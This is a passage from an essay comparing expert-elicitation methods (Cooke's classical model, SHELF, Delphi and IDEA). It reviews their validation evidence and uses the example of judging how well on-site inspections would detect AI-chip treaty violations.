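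Once the weights are fixed, the combined distribution for a target question is the weighted average of the experts' densities:

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_e w_e f_e(x)}{\sum_e w_e}.$$

Analysts often average the experts' quantiles instead of their densities, which can give a very different answer. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the densities keeps both peaks. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaged quantiles failed the calibration test at the 5% level on 18 of 33 panels.

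Another version of the weights uses each expert's information score on the question at hand instead of her average. An expert who gives a wide range on a power monitoring question because she knows little about the subject then loses influence on that question, but not on questions about chip attestation.

### What happens to the experts with no weight

Clients of these studies often ask how an expert they have paid for can end up with zero weight. Cooke and Goossens answer that such an expert is still useful, because the other experts have already supplied what this one knows, and having spare experts makes it possible to check whether the result would hold if another were lost. Hanea and Nane add that even an expert with zero weight helps set the interval for each question. In a study of melting ice sheets, removing one such expert lowered the calibration score of the combined judgments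 from 0.7 to 0.3.

This answer is less reassuring for a question about concealment. Suppose one of ten specialists has spent years defeating chip attestation and knows a method the other nine have never heard of. She thinks inspectors would catch 10 violations in a hundred, and her colleagues think 90. If she fails on the seeds because she is bad at giving quantiles, the formula discards the only distribution that reflects the method. Analysts who use the classical model record the experts' reasoning, so a careful reader might still find out about the method, but the combined estimate would not reflect it.

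### The record on real panels

Cooke and Goossens collected data from 45 panels that analysts had run with the classical model by 2006, on subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to option trading. The panels had 521 experts, who gave about 67,000 distributions. For each panel, Cooke and Goossens scored the performance-weighted combination, the equally weighted combination and the best single expert on the seed questions. The performance-weighted combination beat the other two in 27 panels. In another 15, it was identical to the best expert, who had received all the weight. The equally weighted combination came first in only one panel, on ammonia.

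One panel in the collection dealt with information security, which is fairly close to chip attestation. Its 13 experts answered ten seed questions. Equal weights gave a calibration score of 0.80 and performance weights gave 0.71, a very small difference with only ten questions. The performance-weighted distributions were much more concentrated, with an information score of 1.72 compared with 1.01 for equal weights.

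Individual experts did much worse than the combinations. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that only 133 of 516 experts in panels run after 2006 passed the calibration test at the 5% level. Hanea and Nane found a similar failure rate in the older panels, where 73% of 322 experts failed. If all of the experts had been well calibrated, about 5% would have failed. Most panels had one or two members who passed, but their reputations would not have identified them. Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

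These poor scores do not by themselves justify performance weights. Hanea and Nane also scored 222 combinations of expert judgments from 74 panels, and only 6.7% of the combinations scored below 0.05. A third of the combinations used equal weights. The average of overconfident experts' distributions is usually much better calibrated than the individual distributions, because the experts tend to be confident about different values, which makes the average wider than any one distribution. An analyst can get most of this benefit without using the scores.

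### Scoring the weights on questions they haven't seen

The comparisons in the Delft database are biased towards performance weights, because the analysts scored the combinations on the same seed questions they had used to compute the weights. Colson and Cooke measured the effect of this reuse on 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. When the same questions were used for both steps, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one panel, and the product of calibration and information was typically 3.4 times as high.

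Colson and Cooke then tested the weights on seeds that had not been used to compute them. For a panel with ten seeds, they computed weights from each of the 45 possible sets of eight, scored both combinations on the remaining two, and averaged the results. Performance weights still scored higher in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, but the typical advantage shrank from 3.4 to 1.4.

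The remaining advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted combination had about twice the information of the equally weighted one but only about 75% of its calibration score. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the test to 49 panels in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of them, although their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54.

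Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a user minds each fault. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of calibration modest, with some reason, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average a calibration score of 0.5 and bad experts score thousands of times lower. But performance weights win because the model multiplies the calibration and information scores, so doubling the information while losing a quarter of the calibration counts as an improvement. A government deciding whether to stake its security on a treaty might fear false confidence more than a vague answer, and could reasonably choose equal weights based on the same figures.

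The averages also hide large differences between panels. On the held-out questions, performance weights scored about seven times as high as equal weights for a panel on flight-crew errors, but less than half as high for one on surgical procedures. The quality of the best expert mattered more than the number of experts or seeds, which explained little of this variation. Across the 49 panels, the typical advantage of performance weights was a factor of 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was below. This is a concern for questions about adversaries, because a panel on political violence had one of the lowest top calibration scores, although its 21 seeds made the test stricter than most. An analyst can run the split-seed comparison on their own panel, and Colson and Cooke suggest that the analyst might use equal weights for that study if performance weights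 score worse.

### Clemen's objection

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen became the first to ask how the weights would do on unseen questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the others and scored the result on the question he had removed. Performance weights won in 9 of the 14 panels he tried. Tossing a coin for each panel would do at least that well about 21% of the time, so he had no good evidence that the weights helped.

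Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined probability of tails falls to 0.32. The analyst then scores this new combination on the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the probability of heads to 0.32. Each of the ten tosses therefore gets a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.5, which reduces their overall likelihood by a factor of about 90.

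Part of that drop is a real effect of estimating weights from little data. If the analyst used the four-to-one weights on ten new tosses, about half would come out the way the weights favoured, and the likelihood would typically fall by a factor of two. The rest of the drop arises because the procedure always tests the weights on the observation whose removal tilted them. Cooke is therefore right that the procedure exaggerates the problem, but a fair test would still show some loss.

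As an alternative, Cooke took the 13 panels that had at least 16 seeds, split each panel's seeds in half, and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least that many wins about once in 200 tries, but each panel supplied two comparisons from the same experts, so the evidence is weaker than that. Lin and Cheng removed one seed at a time on larger samples. They found a significant advantage in a sample of 28 panels but none in a sample of 40, though Colson and Cooke say that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ widely from those of the standard software. Colson and Cooke pooled their own results with those of an earlier team that had tried every possible split, and performance weights won in 54 of the 73 panels.

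Much of this validation comes from Cooke and his collaborators, though the data are public, so critics can check them more easily. Some remain unconvinced. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, question whether weighting experts by their scores improves the results, and in a follow-up they insist that only experimental evidence can settle the question. Hanea and Nane, who favour the classical model, agree that equal weights often do well when the user only needs a central estimate.

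### Real differences and unstable weights

Performance weights can help only if some experts really are better than others. In their 2019 paper, Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers within 49 panels. For each seed question, they randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, which spread any lasting skill evenly, and they repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, while luck would produce two or three such panels.

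Cooke and colleagues conclude that this also refutes equal weights, because they think anyone who uses them assumes experts don't differ. But an analyst can believe that some experts are better and still doubt that a dozen seed questions will show which ones. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seeds, eight experts received some weight under at least one of the 560 ways to choose 13 seeds. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to one depending on which three seeds the analyst left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

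If that panel had been estimating detection probabilities, the answer could have been one expert's opinion or another's, depending on three seed questions about something else. An analyst could guard against this by recomputing the combined distribution for every choice and publishing how much it changes. If the median number of violations caught stays between 50 and 60, it doesn't much matter which experts get the most weight, but if it varies between 10 and 90, a single weighted result would obscure a disagreement that the seed questions can't resolve.

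Cooke and Goossens have no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the equally weighted combination is acceptably calibrated. In 7 of their 45 panels, the combination's calibration score was 0.05 or less. In one of these, on how radioactive particles settle out of the air, 13 of the 14 true values lay above the combination's median. An analyst could not have known this without seed questions, so they are worth including even if the analyst intends to use equal weights. They do account for a large part of the work in an elicitation, and most of the Delft studies took between one and three months of work.

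### Ranges may matter more than weights

The 2020 paper also tested single-number forecasts, using each expert's median as a best guess. One seed question asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of 48 experts' medians was 533 because a few very high answers pulled it up. The medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

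Over 570 such questions, the simple average of the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as far as the median of the performance-weighted one. The ratio of these figures suggests that performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. Most of the improvement came from asking the experts for ranges and combining those properly, which doesn't require seed questions. The 12% may also be too high, since Cooke and colleagues appear to have computed the weights from the same questions.

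In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke finds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so enormous errors are much more common than a bell curve would allow. His simulations show that the average of such forecasts may never converge, so adding experts doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the truth. The danger is greatest for quantities without a natural upper limit, such as how many chips a state could divert, because one wild guess can outweigh fifty sensible ones. An estimate of how many violations out of a hundred would be caught can't be off by more than a hundred, which is another reason to ask for detection probabilities in that form.

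## SHELF and the case for a judgment reached in discussion

Under Cooke's protocol, experts answer alone. If only one of ten experts knows a secret way to defeat chip attestation, the analyst can raise or lower her weight, but that won't make the other nine reconsider. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings the experts together so that they can hear her reasons. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, statisticians at the University of Sheffield, developed it as a set of documents, templates and software for running such a meeting. According to the university's *Approaching uncertainty*, they did so because false assumptions easily go unstated or unchallenged and lead to bad decisions.

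### Knowledge that no average can combine

O'Hagan (2019) accepts in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that keeping experts apart protects them from each other's personalities. But he objects that it also stops them from sharing and debating what they know, which he regards as the main benefit of a group.

This matters most when each expert knows a different part of the problem. Suppose a state has tampered with chips in one hall of a data centre. Inspectors will catch it only if they choose the right site, reach the hall before the host clears it, and recognise the tampering. An intelligence analyst has good reason to give the first step a 50% chance. A former inspector, who has spent many hours waiting at gates, gives the second step 60%, and a chip engineer gives the third 90%. Each assumes 80% for the other two steps, which they know little about.

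| | Right site | Hall reached in time | Tampering recognised | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Former inspector | 80% | 60% | 80% | 38% |
| Chip engineer | 80% | 80% | 90% | 58% |
| All three, after sharing what they know | 50% | 60% | 90% | 27% |

The three experts' separate answers average 43%. Once the experts have shared what they know, all three should arrive at 27%, which is lower than any of their original answers. No weighted average of those answers could have produced 27%, because a weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest answers.

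An analyst could reach 27% without a meeting by asking about the three steps separately and relying on a different expert for each. O'Hagan himself recommends splitting hard questions this way, which he calls elaboration. But the analyst has to know the steps in advance. If nobody has mentioned that hosts stall inspectors at the gate, the questionnaire will have only two steps, and the answer will be 45%.

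O'Hagan also asks whose opinion a weighted average represents, since none of the experts holds it. Cooke's defenders can reply that the average doesn't have to be anyone's opinion as long as it does well on seed questions. Performance on those questions seems the more important test for a forecast, so the case for SHELF rests mainly on the exchange of reasons.

### Before anyone speaks

The organisers first choose four to eight experts who are willing to listen. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another expert, and suggests that a very eminent expert with fixed opinions might submit them in writing instead. The organisers then compile an evidence dossier, which the experts read in draft and add to. People give too much weight to evidence that comes easily to mind, especially their own recent work, and the dossier reminds them of the rest. For on-site inspection,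 it might contain histories of access disputes at nuclear sites and the results of trials with doctored circuit boards.

After training and a practice question, the experts agree on an exact definition of the quantity they will estimate, such as how many violations inspectors would catch within 90 days if a hundred states each attempted one violation of a specified kind. Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range, wide enough that they would be very surprised if the true value fell outside it. The facilitator, who runs the meeting, asks the experts to imagine being told that the true value lies just outside their range. Any expert who would believe this, rather than suspect a mistake, should widen the range.

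Next, each expert gives a median, the value they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then give a lower quartile, which splits the values below the median into two equally likely parts, and an upper quartile, which does the same for the values above it.

The order of these questions is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. O'Hagan tested for anchoring among people taking his courses. He asked them how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order, and those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. In a SHELF workshop, the experts write down a low number and a high one before they estimate the median, and O'Hagan expects the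 effects of these two anchors to roughly cancel out.

He also objects to the 5% and 95% quantiles that Cooke uses. When he asked course participants how long a drive to Heathrow might take, their first upper bound averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a time they were 95% confident about or "almost sure" of. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% bound simply give a high number. The poor calibration scores on Cooke's panels fit this explanation, although experts who are overconfident about extreme values may well be overconfident about quartiles too.

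Some facilitators have the experts place chips in bins instead. The facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and an expert who puts three chips in one bin and one in another judges the first three times as likely to contain the true value. Experts find this easy, but people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever bins they see. O'Hagan asked one group for the probability that China would win fewer than 60 medals at the next summer Olympics, and the average answer was 7.7%. He split the same outcome into two bins for another group, whose answers added up to 10.4%. He calls this sample small as well. If the effect is real, a facilitator who splits a bin of 0 to 20 violations caught into 0 to 10 and 10 to 20 could unintentionally make inspections look less reliable. O'Hagan therefore prefers quartiles, or tertiles, which divide the possible values into three equally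 likely parts.

### The rational impartial observer

Software fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the facilitator displays the curves together. The experts explain why their curves differ, citing the dossier where they can. The facilitator encourages quiet members to speak and stops people from repeating themselves. In the inspection example, the former inspector would tell the engineer at this stage what happens at the gate.

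The experts will still disagree afterwards, and O'Hagan doesn't want them to pretend otherwise. The facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing their private answers and listening to the discussion. Such an observer would see some merit in everyone's opinion but find some arguments more convincing than others, and O'Hagan thinks the experts are the best judges of which. A chip engineer can then accept a group distribution that she wouldn't adopt as her own. The result represents the opinion of this imaginary observer, which answers O'Hagan's question about whose opinion it is.

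In his experience, experts have never failed to agree on the observer's distribution. But if every panel agrees, agreement is no evidence that a particular panel has resolved its differences. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that later descriptions of SHELF allow diverging opinions to be averaged when there is no consensus.

### Fitting a distribution for on-site inspection

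O'Hagan recommends asking the group for a different kind of judgment from the one the experts gave in private, because people who have each given a median tend to haggle over a compromise median. For example, the inspection panel might give tertiles in private and then agree as a group on quartiles of 33, 50 and 67 violations caught out of 100.

The software looks for the curve whose probabilities come closest to these. For a fraction between 0 and 1, a natural choice is the beta family, whose density is proportional to

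$$x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}.$$

Raising $a$ moves the curve towards 1, raising $b$ moves it towards 0, and raising both makes it narrower. With $a = b = 2$, which gives the distribution called Beta(2,2), the probability of a value below $x$ is

$$F(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

This comes to 25.5%, 50% and 74.5% at the three agreed values, very close to the 25%, 50% and 75% that the experts intended.

The experts have not yet agreed on probabilities for extreme values, but the curve implies them. Its 5% and 95% points are about 0.14 and 0.86. The facilitator tells the group that the curve gives only a 5% chance that inspectors would catch fewer than 14 violations in a hundred, and asks whether the observer would believe that.

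The intelligence analyst might say no. If states can usually find out which site the inspectors have picked, nearly all the attempts would succeed, and she considers this a real possibility. Suppose her colleagues find the argument convincing and decide that the observer would put the chance of fewer than 14 at about 20%. They still think 86 is a sensible upper limit. They go back to their quartiles and lower them to 17, 37 and 60, which match a Beta(1, 1.5) distribution:

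| Violations caught in 100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, Beta(2,2) | 14 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 86 |
| Revised answer, Beta(1, 1.5) | 3 | 17 | 37 | 60 | 86 |

The experts now put the chance that inspectors would catch fewer than half of the violations at 65%, up from 50%. Inspectors would have to catch at least half to deter a state that would lose, if caught, twice what it hoped to gain, so the revision could change a government's view of the treaty. The experts might never have revised their estimate if they had looked only at their quartiles, which seemed reasonable.

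The same check changed the result of a workshop O'Hagan ran in 2014, in which five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. They rejected the first fitted curve because it was symmetrical and their judgments were not. The curve they chose instead gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%. They knew this was not strictly realistic but thought it accurate enough. A treaty panel should be more reluctant to accept such a shortcut at the low end, because a treaty partner particularly needs to know how badly inspections might fail.

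The tails also depend on the type of curve. A normal curve through the panel's first quartiles has 5% and 95% points of about 9 and 91, and it puts about 5% of its probability on impossible values below 0 or above 100. O'Hagan avoids asking experts for 5% and 95% quantiles because he thinks people judge them badly. The fitted curve supplies these quantiles instead, but the check works only if the same experts notice when one of them is wrong.

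### What can go wrong in the room

Junior members of a group may defer to senior ones, and forceful members may dominate. Groups seeking agreement also tend to become overconfident, which is part of groupthink. SHELF's main safeguard is the private round, which gives the facilitator a written record of each expert's judgment before the discussion. If the group's distribution implies less uncertainty than the spread of private answers, and no argument in the discussion justifies this, the facilitator should suspect groupthink and challenge the result.

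O'Hagan's 2014 workshop is a good test of this safeguard. Four of the five experts had privately put the probability of a rise above 4% at 25% or more, but the group settled on 20%. O'Hagan reports that the experts had reasons for keeping this figure when challenged, but nobody recorded the challenge. He admits that a reader will rightly wonder whether the result is defensible.

Discussion can also make experts' errors more alike. If all the members of an inspection panel rely on the same trial of tamper detection, their agreement adds little to the evidence from that trial. The dossier makes this overlap easier to see, and O'Hagan tells facilitators that an argument isn't twice as valid because two people make it. But he gives them no way to calculate the overlap's effect. Experts who never meet have this problem too. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation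 Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite an analysis that found correlations between experts of 0.67 or more in 93% of the elicitation studies it tested.

Secrecy also complicates discussion on a treaty panel. The intelligence analyst may know that states learn about inspections in advance but be forbidden to explain how she knows. Her colleagues must then either defer to her, which the protocol tries to prevent, or discount what may be the panel's most important evidence. Requiring security clearances for the whole panel would help, but it would shrink the pool of experts and probably rule out a panel with members from both sides of the treaty.

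The facilitator has a lot of influence because they decide when a discussion has stopped being useful and which judgments to challenge. The templates limit this influence by fixing the order of the steps and requiring a written record of each. O'Hagan considers the facilitator's expertise as important as that of the experts, but the SHELF website suggests that an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measures how facilitators affect a group, so there is little evidence for either view. Two governments that distrusted each other's facilitator could run two panels with the same dossier and compare the results.

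The usual SHELF workshop also has no seed questions, so the experts could agree on a well-argued but badly overconfident distribution, and nobody would find out. Outsiders can use the written record to judge the arguments, but not to check how often such arguments have led the group to the right answer. Cooke found that reputation is a poor guide to calibration, and persuasiveness may be no better. A facilitator can add seed questions to a SHELF workshop, but the group then has to discuss each of them.

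### SHELF and Cooke's method on the same questions

In March 2019, Williams and colleagues added seed questions in a study with three specialists in motor neurone disease who were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test. The experts first answered ten seed questions alone, such as what percentage of people with one form of the disease in Ireland were male. They then met and, after seeing the private answers without names, answered the same questions as a group. For Cooke's method, Williams and colleagues computed the weights for each question from the other nine, the procedure Cooke considers unfair to performance weights.

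They compared the answers on three measures. The first is the squared distance between the median and the true value. The second, the logarithmic score, is $-\ln f(r)$, where $f(r)$ is the distribution's density at the true value $r$. The third, the quadratic score, also rewards density at the true value but penalizes concentrated distributions.

| | Squared error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
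|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 0.19 |
| Expert 1 | 2,939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |

Cooke's method had the most accurate medians, and SHELF did best, by a small margin, on the two measures that use the whole distribution. If the logarithmic scores are totals over the ten questions, as seems likely from their size, SHELF's distributions typically put only about 15% more probability density on the true value than Cooke's did.

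Part of SHELF's advantage may have come from clearing up a misunderstanding. Expert 1 differed sharply from the other two on the four questions that asked for a number of people in 100,000 instead of a percentage, but moved closer to them in the discussion. Williams and colleagues think the change of scale may have caused the difference. Cooke's method gave Expert 1 no weight in the final distributions, but without those four questions Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, at 0.45. A similar confusion over units could leave a treaty panel's best expert on concealment with no weight, and a short conversation might prevent it.

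The design favoured SHELF in several ways. The experts had already thought about each question before they answered as a group. Facilitators were present only for the group answers, and the experts said the extra explanation was useful. A fairer test would include experts who answered individually both times, with a facilitator's help. Williams (2022) explains in *Subjective Bayesian Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials* that the lead facilitator was also one of the researchers. The research team knew the answers to the seed questions, so he could have steered the group without meaning to.

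The study may also not have tested Cooke's model as he defined it. The 2020 paper gives one formula, the gap between expected and observed shares, for both the information score and calibration. It also bases the chi-square curve's degrees of freedom on the number of questions, while Cooke bases them on the number of intervals. These may be mistakes in the write-up, but if Williams and colleagues computed the weights as printed, SHELF beat a variant of Cooke's method.

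SHELF's distributions were usually narrower than the others. The discussion may have reduced the experts' uncertainty, or it may have made them overconfident, and ten questions are too few to tell. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

On the questions about the trial itself, equal weights produced distributions with two peaks for three of the five quantities. Williams and colleagues prefer SHELF's single peaks because they see no plausible reason why a test should detect the disease 80% or 100% of the time but not 90%. Two peaks might be plausible for a treaty, because inspectors may catch nearly every violation or almost none, and a compromise on a single peak would hide this. The facilitator could guard against this by asking for the probability that a reliable method of concealment exists,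 and for separate distributions for when it does and when it doesn't.

Williams planned a second comparison with experts who had not helped develop the test, but the pandemic made meetings impossible, so he used a form of Delphi instead. Hanea and colleagues believe that the 2019 study was the first to validate SHELF's performance, and they call its results "very preliminary". They know of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols properly. O'Hagan states in the disclosure for his 2023 talks, *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, that he consults on the method, but he doesn't claim that anyone has proved SHELF to be the best protocol.

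A treaty panel doesn't need to choose one method in advance. The experts already answer privately before the discussion, so an analyst who has included seed questions can apply Cooke's weights to those answers and publish the result next to the group's distribution. If the two differ as much as 43% and 27%, a government can look in the record for the argument that changed the experts' minds and decide whether to believe it.

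## Delphi and IDEA and the case for anonymous rounds

Experts in a SHELF workshop hear each other's reasons, but they also learn who holds which view, so a junior engineer may defer to a famous one. In the Delphi method, experts receive each other's reasons without names. Researchers at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the method around 1950 to answer a question about an adversary.

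### How many bombs a Soviet planner would need

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to take the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range had narrowed to 167 to 360. RAND's 1951 report on the experiment stayed secret for ten years, and Dalkey and Helmer described the work publicly in 1963.

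The experts' highest answer was a hundred times the lowest at the start and only about twice the lowest at the end. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer say the method's purpose is to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. The experts came close to a consensus, but nobody could check whether it was reliable because the Soviet bombing they were asked about never happened.

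Experts could converge this much without learning anything about bombs. Suppose that after each round every expert moves halfway towards the group's median on a logarithmic scale, purely to fit in. A spread of 100 to 1 shrinks to 10 to 1 after one round, about 3 to 1 after two, and less than 2 to 1 after three. The median doesn't change, so if it was wrong in the first round, it is just as wrong in the last. Dalkey and Helmer's experts may well have had better reasons for moving, but the ranges alone can't show that.

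Not everyone outside the panel accepted the consensus, either. According to heise online, the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed the study, while the Navy rejected it. Governments negotiating a treaty would have at least as much at stake in a panel's estimate.

### What the anonymous rounds protect

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes the features that define Delphi. Experts usually answer by questionnaire, and the organisers don't tell the group who gave which answer. The organisers repeat the questions over several rounds and control what the experts learn in between, usually a statistical summary of the previous answers. They express the group's opinion as a statistic, such as the median, so the experts don't have to agree on a number.

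Anonymity makes it easier for panelists to report flaws and revise their estimates. Suppose a panel on chip attestation includes the designer of the scheme and a junior engineer who has found a way to extract its secret key. In a meeting, she would have to contradict him in front of people who might one day hire her, and he would have to admit the flaw in front of people who admire his work. In a Delphi study, she can describe the attack without risking her career, and he can lower his estimate without anyone knowing.

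The organisers can also make sure that unusual views get a hearing. In the four-questionnaire version that Helmer described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), they invite any expert whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or reconsider it. They would therefore ask an engineer why she expects inspectors to catch 5 violations in 100 when most of her colleagues expect about 75.

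The drawback of this rule is that only people with unusual answers have to justify them, so an expert who is busy, or unsure how to explain a hunch, can avoid the work by moving towards the middle. An expert who gives in to the median in private conforms just as much as one who gives in to a loud colleague. *Delphi Critique*, a hostile review of the method, accuses it of producing "manipulated group suggestion".

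Anonymity also protects a dissenter, but her opinion can still be lost when the group's answers are reduced to a median. Suppose seven experts estimate how many of 100 violations inspectors would catch, and they answer 5, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 75. If the engineer who said 5 persuades the two colleagues with the next-lowest estimates to adopt hers, the median is still 75. If she persuades a third, it drops to 5. The organisers should publish every final answer with its reasons, because the median can hide a minority view.

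Anonymity would pose two further problems for a treaty panel in particular. Few people work on AI verification, so panellists may recognise each other from their arguments. Panellists also couldn't see what experience lies behind an argument. A claim such as "Hosts often stall inspectors at the gate" is more convincing from someone who has waited there, but the other panellists wouldn't know whether the writer had. The organisers could attach a short description of relevant experience to each argument, but this might reveal who wrote it.

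### When the rounds improve the answer

Later researchers tested Delphi on questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than an average of separate answers or an ordinary discussion group, but not consistently more accurate than groups using other structured methods. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differed from the original method, for example in how expert the panellists were and what feedback they received.

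Further rounds improve the group's answer if the experts who know least change their estimates most, and the feedback affects whether they do. An expert who is guessing has good reason to move when she reads a strong argument, while one who knows the subject can judge whether the argument is sound. If the feedback is only a median, a panellist learns that others disagree but not why. She then has little except her own confidence to help her decide whether to move, and the less confident panellists are not always the ones who are wrong. On a question about concealment, the expert with the crucial piece of knowledge may be furthest from the median and so under the most pressure to move.

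### IDEA and its four questions

IDEA is a newer form of Delphi whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the question and gives a private first estimate. The experts then discuss the estimates and privately revise their own, and the analyst combines the results, usually by averaging them. As in SHELF, the experts hear each other's arguments, but they don't have to agree on a joint distribution. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and clarify the question.

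For each quantity, the experts answer four questions. An inspection panel might ask them about 100 attempted violations of a specified kind:

1. What is the lowest plausible number that inspectors would catch?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

IDEA's format is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts choose a range first and then say how confident they are in it, rather than giving a bound at a set level of confidence, which O'Hagan thinks people judge badly.

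The analyst still has to put everyone's ranges on the same footing, which usually means stretching them in proportion. Suppose an expert answers 20, 80, 55 and 70%. To turn her range into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70:

$$55 - 35 \times \tfrac{90}{70} = 10, \qquad 55 + 25 \times \tfrac{90}{70} \approx 87.$$

If she had been only 50% confident, the stretched range would cover the whole scale from 0 to 100. The width therefore depends heavily on her answer to the fourth question. The proportional rule is also only a convention, and there is no particular reason to think her uncertainty follows it.

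Hanea, Hemming and colleagues have tested IDEA on questions whose answers became known later, including geopolitical events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. On the reef questions, the pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individual members, and the second round improved them further. Cooke's panels also gained a great deal from pooling without any discussion, so the second-round improvement is better evidence for the rounds than the benefit of pooling is. However, none of the reef questions involved anyone trying to hide the answer.

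### A three-hour panel on government AI

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop that used IDEA for a question about AI and government secrecy. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered the first AI system that could speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold. They estimated the probability that a project led by the US government will develop it, assuming that someone in the United States does so by the end of 2035. Their median probabilities averaged 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the experts.

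The organisers chose IDEA over Delphi because they thought Delphi would require a consensus that was implausible on such a hard question and would give a false sense of certainty. Dalkey's version doesn't strictly require consensus, since the group's answer is a statistic. Participants entered their forecasts in an app, which showed them to the others under pseudonyms. They then discussed their disagreements aloud, so the anonymity was only partial.

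The average 90% range ran from 11% to 61%. Because a range for the probability of a single event needs a definition, the organisers asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's answer. This is an alternative to asking about 100 imaginary attempts, and it prompts experts to think about what they might not know. But the ranges can't be scored, because there is no such forecaster to consult.

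The organisers report that the workshop barely changed the participants' minds, citing an $R^2$ of 0.9 between first and final forecasts, where 1 would be perfect prediction. But a high $R^2$ mainly shows that the disagreements lasted, since it would be exactly 1 even if everyone had raised their forecast by ten points. Eight of the eleven participants did revise upwards after seeing data on 35 earlier American technologies, though the organisers describe the changes as fairly small on average.

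The rounds did help in two ways that the $R^2$ doesn't capture. Several participants had overlooked a condition in a question about military control and corrected their invalid early answers. The two participants with the lowest final forecasts also widened their narrow initial ranges, one from 2%–16% to 0%–35% and the other from 0%–25% to 1%–40%. Some others narrowed theirs, and the average width hardly changed.

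The workshop took only three hours. Its organisers consider IDEA too new for anyone to have assessed its accuracy over long periods, and they cite just two studies of Delphi's accuracy over decades.

### Breaking an attack into steps

Other researchers have used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps criminals. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide the risk from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps needed for an attempt to succeed, and the damage from a success. They ask experts how AI of a given ability would change each of these. A typical question is how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular test problem is the hardest coding task its AI can reliably do.

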